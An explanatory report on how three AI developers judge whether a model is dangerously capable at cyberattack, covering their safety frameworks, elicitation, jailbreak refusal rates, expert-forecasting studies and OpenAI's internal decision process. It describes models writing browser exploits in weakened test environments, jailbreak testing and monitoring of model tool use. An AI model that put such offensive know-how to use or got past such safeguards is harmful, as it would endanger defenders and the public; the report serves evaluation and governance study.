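# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind Judge Whether a Model Is Dangerously Capable at Cyberattack

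## What is a cyber capability determination, and what follows from it?

A cyber capability determination is an AI developer's decision about whether one of its models is so good at hacking that it needs stronger protections. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) all have to judge the hacking ability of their most advanced models. Hacking skills are useful to both attackers and defenders. A model that can find a flaw in a web browser can help the browser's engineers fix it, or help a criminal break into the computers of people who use the browser.

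Each of the three companies has published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company watches for and what it will do when they appear. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of ability, described in words, at which the company promises to do more. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compares such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and finds recurring commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability emerges before the protections are ready. The frameworks deal with extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which is far more than most hacking causes.

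The frameworks are young, and the companies rewrite them often. Anthropic adopted the first version of its policy in September 2023. That autumn, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that developers specify risk thresholds in advance and prepare to pause if protections were missing. OpenAI (2023) introduced a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind followed with its own framework in May 2024. OpenAI's version 2, of 15 April 2025, dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, leaving only High and Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.0 in February 2026 and version 3.4 on 8 July. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April. OpenAI's version 2 appears to be still in force, because the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with a model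 in November, uses the same risk categories and two levels. A document that OpenAI (2026) published in May to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union also keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

### Terms from computer security and testing

Some software flaws let an outsider do things the owner never meant to allow. An exploit is code, or a sequence of inputs, that takes advantage of such a flaw, for example to run commands on somebody else's machine. If the software's maintainers know about the flaw, they can repair it, and users who install the update are protected from it. A zero-day is a flaw the maintainers don't know about, so no repair exists yet and even careful users are exposed.

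A hardened target is a system whose defenders have made it difficult to attack. They have installed the available patches, switched off unneeded services and restricted what each program may do. A modern browser, for instance, runs web pages inside a sandbox, which keeps a malicious page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker needs one flaw to take control of the page and usually another to get out of the sandbox. Much of the disagreement about dangerous capability concerns how hardened a target must be for a successful attack on it to count.

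Testers use exercises of different sizes. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program and retrieves a hidden string of text, the "flag", which proves the break-in. These challenges are easy to grade, but somebody has planted the solution. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the attacker has to work from one machine to the next. Some ranges have planted routes too, but *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes one that imitates a company network and has no intentional way in.

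Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out everything a model can do. A model that refuses to write an exploit, or lacks the tools to run one, will score badly however capable it is. OpenAI has therefore committed to testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, at the most capable settings and with the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps). These tests are meant to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model.

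Safeguards limit harm from a model that has dangerous cyber capabilities. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users do with it, restricting who gets access, and protecting its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals and run the model without monitoring.

### Four decisions that are easy to confuse

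OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a convenient example because the company made four different decisions in about four weeks.

One decision is whether the model has reached a capability threshold. This concerns only what the model is able to do, so testers want its safeguards disabled. The AI Security Institute, for example, tested Astra with the cyber safeguards disabled, so its results do not show what an ordinary user could do with the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

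Whether the safeguards are sufficient is a separate question that requires different evidence. The same announcement included a finding that Astra's protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The relevant numbers for that finding are refusal rates. On a set of tests that use jailbreaks, which are tricks meant to get past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can refuse most requests and still be good at hacking, and the public version of a model with a perfect score on a hacking test may still refuse to hack.

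Then the company has to decide whether to release the model, to whom and in what form. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's broad release on 3 September, two days after the Critical finding. OpenAI's rules allow it to release a Critical model if it judges the safeguards good enough, and the release can be partial. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first and to widen access for defensive work later.

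The remaining decision is whether to change the framework itself. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it would "evolve" its framework to bring its newer safeguards together and to reflect what future models can do. When it published version 2 of the framework in 2025, it already expected to update it again before any of its models reached Critical. This decision deserves as much attention as the others, since a company that writes its own thresholds can also move them. Anthropic requires its board to approve changes to its policy, and Google reviews its framework at least once a year.

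Competitors' behaviour can affect decisions about safeguards and release without changing the finding about capability. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer. Google may consider what other public models can already do when weighing the risk its own release would add. If an argument about competitors plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report, the company's periodic published assessment of its models' risks.

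### How the three companies word the threshold

The three companies do not draw the line in the same place, and one of them draws no formal line for cyber at all.

| Threshold | What defines it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either because it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" systems or because it can automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in real operations | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour for large-scale internal use |
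| OpenAI, Critical | With tools but with nobody guiding it, the model finds zero-days of every degree of seriousness and builds working exploits for them, across "many hardened real-world critical systems"; or it devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Safeguards during development too; a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what would meet a Critical standard |
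| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | The model gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm on a severe scale | A safety case and internal review before outside release; a recommended level of security for the weights |
| Anthropic | No cyber row in the threshold table | No consequence tied to a cyber threshold |

OpenAI's High level mainly covers models that let attackers do far more of what they already know how to do. Critical, the higher level, covers attacks for which defenders have no precedent. Each level has two criteria, and a model needs to meet only one of them. OpenAI treated the three GPT-5.6 models as High rather than Critical in cybersecurity. It reported that the two stronger models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against hardened targets.

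Google's wording describes how much harm a model could add, whereas OpenAI's describes what the model can do. Google uses the term "uplift" for the help a model gives an attacker beyond what the attacker would have without it, and measures it against a world without generative AI. Applying Google's wording to a model requires estimating who would use the model, for what, and how much damage would result. Google's wording is therefore closer to what people worry about, but further from what a test can measure directly. OpenAI's wording also contains terms that are open to interpretation ("many", "hardened", "critical"), so neither company can make its determination from a test score alone.

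The consequences of reaching a threshold also differ. OpenAI's Critical level applies even during development, because OpenAI reasons that a sufficiently capable model could do damage from inside the laboratory. For models that reach its cyber threshold, Google requires deployment safeguards only before outside release. Such a model also needs a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must accept it before release. Google covers the danger of a model acting on its own under separate thresholds for misalignment and AI research.

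Google recommends protecting the weights at "Security Level 2+", a baseline from the research organisation RAND with extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. It concedes that such a model might interest well-resourced states, but argues that automated defence and social adaptation make costlier security unwarranted. It can also accept a lower level if it judges the existing protection adequate, for instance because other developers protect similar models to the same degree. OpenAI's halt clause is stricter as written, although OpenAI itself decides when the standard it has specified is good enough.

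Anthropic lists four thresholds: help with known types of chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key domains. Hacking skill might be relevant to the last two, but no level of it triggers a threshold by itself. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover at least these four threats. The company can add others, including cyber, and must explain how it chose which threats to assess. It also reserves the right to delay or withhold a model in cases the policy does not cover. In practice, an outsider who thinks a Claude model has become too good at hacking cannot point to a cyber threshold in the policy that the model has crossed.

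### Reached, not reached, or not ruled out

A company can conclude that a model has reached a threshold, as OpenAI did for Astra in September, or that it has not, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 at the Critical level. It can also say that it does not know, but that the evidence is strong enough to take the possibility seriously. OpenAI initially reached this third conclusion about Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it said that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability after expert assessments and several days of internal tests.

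Doubt about whether a model has reached a capability threshold is partly a sign that testing is unfinished. But it is difficult to remove, because a failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. A working attack on a hardened system is good evidence that the model can attack such systems, while a failed attempt may only mean that the testers used poor tools or gave up too early. OpenAI accepts this in its framework, which treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. A company that waited for a firm finding of "reached" before acting would be running the model under its old protections during the weeks when it knew least about what the model could do.

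Immediately after the August verdict, OpenAI introduced isolated testing environments, tighter network access and stronger protection for the weights, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also required monitoring for every use of Astra with tools, rather than only for certain training runs and evaluations. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The firm verdict came 25 days after the August one.

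OpenAI's written rules don't fit this middle verdict well. They list three next steps after a capability review: find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or order deeper research. Elsewhere, OpenAI calls for extra safeguards on models that have reached Critical or that it forecasts will reach it, and promises to begin work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a line. These rules leave it unclear whether "cannot rule out" is enough to trigger the halt on development. In August OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls.

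Google accounts for uncertainty at an earlier stage. Its alert thresholds are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. After an alert, Google examines the model more closely and prepares a response plan, which may include raising the alert threshold if the model turns out to be far from the critical level. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so any doubts have to appear in the text of its reports.

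A company could settle into the middle verdict, getting credit for caution without ever making a claim that somebody else could prove wrong. How serious this is depends on what protections come with the verdict. If they are the same ones that "reached" would bring, the company gains little by staying vague, and the public loses mainly information. OpenAI's wording is already imprecise here. Its GPT-5.6 system card describes "treating" the models as High, which could mean either that they have the ability or that the company is being cautious, while its August post says it had "assessed" GPT-5.6 Sol at that level.

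## Why do test scores not settle whether a threshold has been crossed?

A test score counts the tasks a model completed under laboratory conditions, with particular tools and a particular budget, while a capability threshold describes what the model could do to systems that somebody is defending. Getting from the score to a judgment about the threshold takes several inferences, and competent people can disagree about each one even when they have the same scores.

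The companies acknowledge that test scores alone do not settle the question. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends a "holistic" assessment that draws on several kinds of evidence, because a single test is unlikely to give a clear answer. But the members have not settled how much evidence is enough, or which combination of results shows that a model has crossed a threshold.

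### From the score to the verdict

Reviewers first have to decide whether a score fairly measures ability. Many capture-the-flag challenges and their solutions are public. A model that met a solution during training may reproduce it without being able to solve a similar problem, which makes its score too high. A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) can also become saturated, meaning that models complete nearly every task. A much better model then scores almost the same as its predecessor. Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges that several developers use, has been moving toward saturation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55% the following year. Reviewers should mark down scores inflated by memorized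 solutions and treat saturated scores as a minimum, but they have no formula for the size of either correction.

The companies also have to allow for weak elicitation, meaning tests that don't bring out everything a model can do. Each company equips its models differently for testing, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that the lack of a standard makes developers' results hard to compare. Two companies could report different scores for equally capable models because one built better tools. Any round of testing gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, so someone has to guess how much further a patient attacker would get.

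Success on test tasks also may not carry over to real systems. A capture-the-flag exercise is set up with a flaw to find and a defined goal, whereas a real attacker often doesn't know whether there is a flaw or what would count as success. Cyber ranges are more realistic, but they usually lack human defenders who might notice the intrusion and respond. The security firm Irregular argues in *CyScenarioBench* that tests of separate tasks need to be combined with tests of whole operations, where each decision depends on earlier ones.

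Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws the model had found in the Firefox browser, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026). The model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, at a cost of about $4,000. Both worked only in a test environment from which Anthropic had removed some of a modern browser's protections, including the sandbox. This is good evidence that the model had some skill at writing exploits, but weak evidence that it could attack Firefox as people actually run it. A table of results that listed "two exploits" would not show the difference.

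Even if developers knew exactly what a model can do, they would still have to interpret the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's Critical level requires working exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. If a model breaks into three of the five such systems that testers try, whether that counts as "many" depends on how the testers picked the five and whether the three represent thousands of similar systems elsewhere. "Hardened" is no easier to interpret. The Frontier Model Forum finds limited agreement on what counts as security "best practice", and notes that with words like "significant" and "material", each developer has to decide how much help to attackers is too much.

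It suggests a partial remedy, which is to test models on the steps that usually hold attackers back, such as finding a zero-day, writing complex malware or gaining higher privileges inside a network. Testers would check whether the model performs these steps "significantly better" than the other resources an attacker could use. This is sensible because it directs effort to the abilities that matter most, but "significantly" is still undefined.

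Google's wording concerns added harm, so applying it also requires an estimate of what attackers and defenders would each do with the model. Halstead and Righetti expect models that are better at finding and exploiting flaws to raise the risk in the short term, within two weeks to three months of release, because people take time to install patches. They find the longer-term effect ambiguous, partly because developers will be able to fix new software before they ship it. The added harm may therefore look large over three months but small over three years, so the company also has to choose the period over which to estimate it.

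### An invented example

Suppose, using made-up figures, that a certain kind of cyberattack costs its victims $2 billion in an average year, and that a company has to decide whether its new model gives attackers "sufficient uplift". Two experts study the same test scores. One thinks the model would multiply the expected losses by 1.5, adding $1 billion a year, while the other thinks it would multiply them by 4, adding $6 billion.

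If the company had set the threshold beforehand, both experts would agree that the model crosses it at $500 million but not at $10 billion. Their disagreement matters only if the threshold is between $1 billion and $6 billion. If the company sets no figure, it can announce either verdict while reporting every score and quoting both experts accurately.

Averaging the two opinions doesn't help much, because the result depends on the kind of average used. The ordinary average of 1.5 and 4 is 2.75, which gives $3.5 billion of added harm. The geometric mean, a common way to average multipliers, is about 2.45 and gives $2.9 billion. If the bar were $3 billion, the first result would be above it and the second below. The $2 billion baseline is also an estimate, and if the true figure were half as large, every figure for added harm would be halved too.

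### What experts add

Companies consult security specialists because they can judge things that a score leaves out. In open-ended red-teaming, specialists work with the model directly and follow whatever looks promising, so they can find abilities that no test covers. They may also recognise that an impressive result relies on a trick that would fail against a real company, or that a modest result removes the hardest part of an attack.

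Red-teaming results are hard to compare because they depend on who took part and what they happened to try, whereas benchmarks at least give every model the same tasks. If one specialist calls a model "about as good as a strong junior colleague" and another calls it "alarming", nobody can say whether they disagree.

Controlled trials are a more rigorous way of involving people. Researchers give some participants access to a model, limit others to ordinary tools such as search engines, and compare the two groups' performance. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) describes a study, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute, of how AI access affects hacking by people below expert level. Such trials measure uplift more directly than any benchmark. But Murray and colleagues point out that trials are expensive and cover only existing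 models, and that nobody can run a realistic one in which elite state hackers attack espionage targets. In those cases, evaluators have little choice but to ask experts for an estimate.

### How far apart the estimates are

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has tried to express expert judgment in numbers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports its pilot study, which looked at one step of one attack. In the scenario, a criminal group has tricked its way into a large American company and now has to develop and deploy malware there. Without an AI model, the group's chance of success is 25%, a figure the researchers took from professional forecasters. The experts estimated how this chance would change if the group had a model that could solve a given Cybench task but nothing harder.

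They did this for five tasks, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took. The experts worked in two groups. For each task, they wrote down an estimate, discussed it within their group and revised it. SaferAI invited twenty people and seven finished. The researchers dropped two who had misunderstood the question, leaving five complete sets of answers. The table gives the range of revised estimates in each group. For the two easiest tasks, it includes answers from two people who did not go on to the other three.

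| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

The groups began close together and ended more than thirty points apart. They had read the same task descriptions, so they were not disagreeing about what the model could do. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that can solve hard problems. Group B thought that real malware development involves many messy, connected problems, and that success at isolated puzzles is little preparation for it. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about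 whether a challenge was hard and more about whether it resembled a real network.

Murray and colleagues summarise the result for a model that masters Cybench as a 40–65% chance of success, but none of the five final estimates for the hardest task falls within that range. The summary is a fair average of two groups, but a decision-maker could easily take it to mean that the participants broadly agree on about 50%. With three people in one group and two in the other, the average also depends heavily on who accepted the invitation. And because the people within each group had talked to one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

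The pilot's lesson for testing was that "building more CTFs won't help", because the experts disagreed about what success at these challenges means. But some of the disagreement came from the question itself, which left participants asking how well defended the company was and whether the model could solve the task once or every time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a later SaferAI paper, settles the second point by specifying that the model solves the task more than nine times in ten and mostly fails at harder ones.

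SaferAI's larger study, which Murray and colleagues published in December 2025, moves from one step of an attack to a year's losses. For each of nine kinds of attack, it estimates

expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The researchers calculate the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each step, given that the attacker has completed the one before. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine experts judged only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, because even one scenario could require about 50 estimates from each person in each of two rounds. For the other eight, the researchers had an AI model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) play the part of five different experts, and one human specialist checked its estimates for implausible values.

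The human experts varied much more in their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than in their estimates of probabilities. For quantities, the spread also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 1, while an estimate of how many criminals will take up a new tool has no upper limit.

Multiplying the factors can turn modest disagreements into large ones. In the invented example, one expert estimated that the model would multiply losses by 1.5, and the other estimated 4. With four factors, raising each by about 11% gives the first result, and raising each by about 41% gives the second. Two experts could differ by that much on every factor and still think they roughly agreed.

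The experts' confidence was not a reliable guide to who was right. If experts know when their view is unusual, they should give wider ranges when their estimates are further from the group's average. Murray and colleagues calculated the correlation between range width and distance from the average for each expert, and got values from 0.08, which is almost no relationship, to 0.8. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They argue that the numbers are still worth publishing because they let experts find exactly where they disagree, which is difficult when everybody has only said "significant".

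Jakub Krys, a co-author of the larger SaferAI study, said that in the team's experience, experts give better answers when the question is split up. He was replying to the objection that experts could look at everything known about a model and estimate the yearly damage directly.

The worm study gives his view some support. Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group, studied worms that destroy or lock up data. Worms are malicious programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. The researchers surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Thirteen superforecasters answered in each of two rounds, while the number of experts fell from eight to four.

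In the survey, experts and superforecasters gave answers roughly in line with history when asked for the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026, assuming no further progress in AI. When the same people estimated the total yearly damage from all such worms, the median expert's answer was about $15 billion and the median superforecaster's about $10 billion. Past attacks imply something like $1 billion a year, and Halstead and Righetti consider the survey's totals implausible.

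Respondents also estimated the risk if AI removed the main obstacle to such worms. They were told to assume that a study had found a quarter of moderately skilled hackers able, with an AI model and three months of full-time work, to write what Halstead and Righetti call an "elite exploit", which spreads without any action by the victim, gives the attacker extensive control and works on widely used software. They also had to assume that anyone could download the model without safeguards. The median expert then put the chance of a $10 billion worm in 2026 at 41%, and the median superforecaster put it at 15%. Each figure was at least three times that group's estimate without the new ability. The groups agreed fairly well on how much the risk would multiply but less well on its overall level, which suggests that a threshold based on relative increase might produce fewer disputes than one based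 on total harm.

Halstead and Righetti also built their own formula. For each of five classes of attacker, from amateurs to leading states, they multiply the chance that the class is capable of a worm attack by the chance that somebody in it is willing. If the result for class *i* is *p*ᵢ, then

expected damage from the first attack = [1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₅)] × damage per attack.

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. The result was billions of dollars of extra damage a year, but the top of each 90% interval was 10 to 100 times the bottom. The respondents disagreed most about how willing states are to attack and how capable mid-level attackers are, and no test of an AI model could resolve either question.

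Halstead and Righetti had a numerical threshold (a quarter of hackers, three months) but still could not say whether a current model had reached it. They find it "difficult to rule out" that a freely available version of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would reach it without safeguards. Anthropic's published results came from expert teams with very large computing budgets, and nobody had run the trial with moderately skilled hackers that the definition calls for.

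### No outcome to check against

Forecasters usually improve by finding out when they were wrong, but experts who judge cyber risk rarely find out. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, explain that the chance of a given attacker beating a given defence is a rate that holds under certain assumptions, and that any single outcome is compatible with many different rates. A company's own actions make mistakes even harder to detect. If it restricts a model it judges dangerous and no disaster follows, the restrictions may have worked or the model may have been harmless.

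Lorenz and Fritz propose a way to make expert panels at least faster and easier to repeat. In the standard procedure, the Delphi method, experts estimate alone, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons and then revise. Three rounds typically take three to four months, much longer than OpenAI took to reach its firm verdict on Astra. Lorenz and Fritz replace the experts with AI models that play different specialists. They tested these panels by having them predict how well various AI agents score on three hacking benchmarks. The predictions of panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 and missed by around five percentage points on average.

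Predicting benchmark scores well is impressive, but it does not show that a panel can judge what the scores mean for real attacks, which is what SaferAI's human experts disagreed about. Lorenz and Fritz accept that risk estimates cannot be checked against the actual risk, and use agreement with human panels as supporting evidence, though that evidence is mixed. Their panels agreed with the human experts on most quantities, and they traced a persistent gap in SaferAI's ransomware scenario to an ambiguous question. In SaferAI's own comparison, the simulated experts stayed close to the humans on probabilities, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, so a company could get a more reassuring number by choosing its panel.

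Experts make one kind of prediction that events can test, which is when a capability will arrive, and the dates they give have tended to be too late. In the worm survey, the median expert expected AI to enable hackers to write elite exploits in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates too conservative because of Mythos. Their panel was small, but a larger one in biology did no better. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists and 22 forecasters. The median respondent thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030, but when the researchers ran the comparison, existing models already matched such a team.

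## Who decides at OpenAI, and by what steps?

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision.

### From test results to a decision

OpenAI first establishes whether the framework applies. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and AI agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones. It can also apply again to an existing model, for instance if OpenAI decides to publish the weights. The SAG decides unclear cases. It also approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. The thresholds are based on these accounts, so the SAG has some influence on the verdict before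 anyone runs a test.

Every covered model then goes through a set of automated tests. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign, but not proof, that the model has reached a capability threshold. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for example, the indicative threshold on a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures is 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with doctorates. Setting the score in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

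Staff compile the results, and anything that affects how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report and submit it to the SAG. If the group finds that the model has crossed the threshold, it recommends the corresponding safeguards. If not, it can recommend taking no further action. It can also ask for deeper research, such as expert red-teaming or work by outside evaluators.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also reviews a Safeguards Report, which describes how the model could cause severe harm, how well the protections work and what risk remains. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose additions or different terms of release. OpenAI expects the group to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Its recommendations then go to the chief executive or a delegate, whom the framework calls "OpenAI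 Leadership". Risks that develop quickly go through a fast track, in which the SAG handles the report urgently and its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership.

The SAG "determines" whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but leadership makes "all final decisions". OpenAI's framework does not specify whether a chief executive may declare a model to be below High after the SAG has found that it is High. A chief executive who disagreed with the SAG might not need to overrule that finding, since leadership also decides whether to release the model and whether to accept the remaining risk.

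### What "holistic judgment" permits

Test results inform the determination, which under the framework also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's only example of such evidence is information about how sound the tests were.

This lets the SAG place a model above a threshold even if its scores fell short, for instance because elicitation was weak or a red-teamer discovered something. Refusals are another reason to adjust upwards. On its biology tests, OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer when judging whether a model has crossed a threshold.

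Conversely, if a model passes every test, the SAG might still discount the scores as inflated. The Preparedness Framework is less clear about this case. It describes the "not crossed" finding only for models whose scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, although its list of options is not exhaustive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document explaining how the company meets new laws, settles the question. Its version of the same clause covers a determination that a threshold "has or has not been reached", and OpenAI adds that passing a test does not establish that a model has reached a threshold.

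Neither document assigns weights to different kinds of evidence or states how sure the SAG must be. There is a good case for some of this freedom, because a fixed rule would bind OpenAI to a test's results even after someone found that the test was broken. It would also give the company an incentive to choose tests its models were likely to fail. But the clause is so broad that opposite verdicts on the same Capabilities Report could both comply with it, so a critic cannot show that OpenAI broke the rule just by pointing to a score.

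### Who can overrule whom

The rules leave a lot to judgment, so it matters what the people making those judgments have the power to do. OpenAI sets out their powers in an appendix to the Preparedness Framework.

| Who | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses capability and the risk left after safeguards; recommends next steps, with reasons | Cannot block a decision by withholding its advice |
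| Chair of the group | Makes any final decision the group needs | Leadership appoints the chair and expects the role to rotate |
| OpenAI Leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) | Appoints the group's members and chair; makes all final decisions, including on release; can act without the group | The board can reverse its decisions |
| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Can review decisions and require reports and information from leadership | The framework gives the power of reversal to the board |
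| Board of directors | Can reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary" | No decision goes to it automatically |

The SAG is therefore an advisory body, and OpenAI says explicitly that it cannot "filibuster". Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. OpenAI says this is meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, but it also lets leadership drop a member who gives unwelcome advice by not renewing the term. The chair has the last word within the group, so a recommendation may not reflect the view of most members. The framework requires OpenAI to document the group's decision and reasoning but does not mention votes or dissenting opinions.

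Having one person decide makes it clear who is responsible and lets the company respond quickly when a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. An advisory group with a veto could delay safety measures as well as releases. The weakness is that the chief executive, who has commercial reasons to release a model, also chooses the people who advise on whether releasing it is safe.

The board is the only body in this chain that can overrule the chief executive, but its members must first learn about a questionable decision and choose to take it up. The Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes", but the framework does not require leadership to tell the committee when it rejects the SAG's advice. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information, and can report suspected violations of the framework.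 The SAG may seek independent expert opinions on the evidence, but it does not have to.

The quality of the SAG's advice depends on the staff who prepare the evidence, and how those staff were organised came into dispute in the summer of 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this. Both accounts agree that different senior people lead different areas of the work. Constantin objects that no single team now sees the whole picture, whereas an OpenAI spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The SAG's formal powers stayed the same under either account.

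### Legal responsibility and the planned rewrite

The Frontier Governance Framework assigns compliance with California's law on frontier AI to OpenAI OpCo LLC, and compliance with the European Union's code of practice to OpenAI Ireland Limited. The Irish company's board of directors oversees the risks for EU purposes. The document refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework for how OpenAI decides on releases, so the chief executive still has the final say and the SAG still advises.

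The newer document also sets a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework: a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It sorts cyber ability into three tiers, the top one repeating the definition of Critical almost word for word. The middle tier repeats most of the definition of High, but adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations".

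More people have a formal role in changing the newer document than in changing the Preparedness Framework. The SAG, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel are among those who may propose an update, and OpenAI's legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to the Irish board "for oversight", which does not require their approval. It must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. For changes to the Preparedness Framework, as for other decisions under it, the SAG reviews a proposal and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. Leadership could therefore change the SAG's powers this way, though the board could reverse the decision.

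Such a change may be coming. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The framework calls for a review at least once a year, but a review does not have to produce a new version, so the age of version 2 does not by itself put OpenAI in breach. However, OpenAI has apparently applied its Critical threshold for the first time under rules it had expected to update before any model reached that level.

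### The first High designation

OpenAI first applied its High cyber safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released on 5 February 2026. When it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI placed that model below High but predicted that others would cross the threshold "in the near future". It also placed the next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. It wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached High, but could not rule the possibility out. This precaution is easy to mistake for a finding because the safeguards are the same in both cases and "the first High model" is a natural shorthand.

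To decide what to test, OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that caused severe harm. It concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI tested exploit-finding with professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, automation with its own cyber range, and consistency with CVE-Bench, a public benchmark in which the model attacks web applications with known flaws. The model did not receive a description of the flaw or the application's source code.

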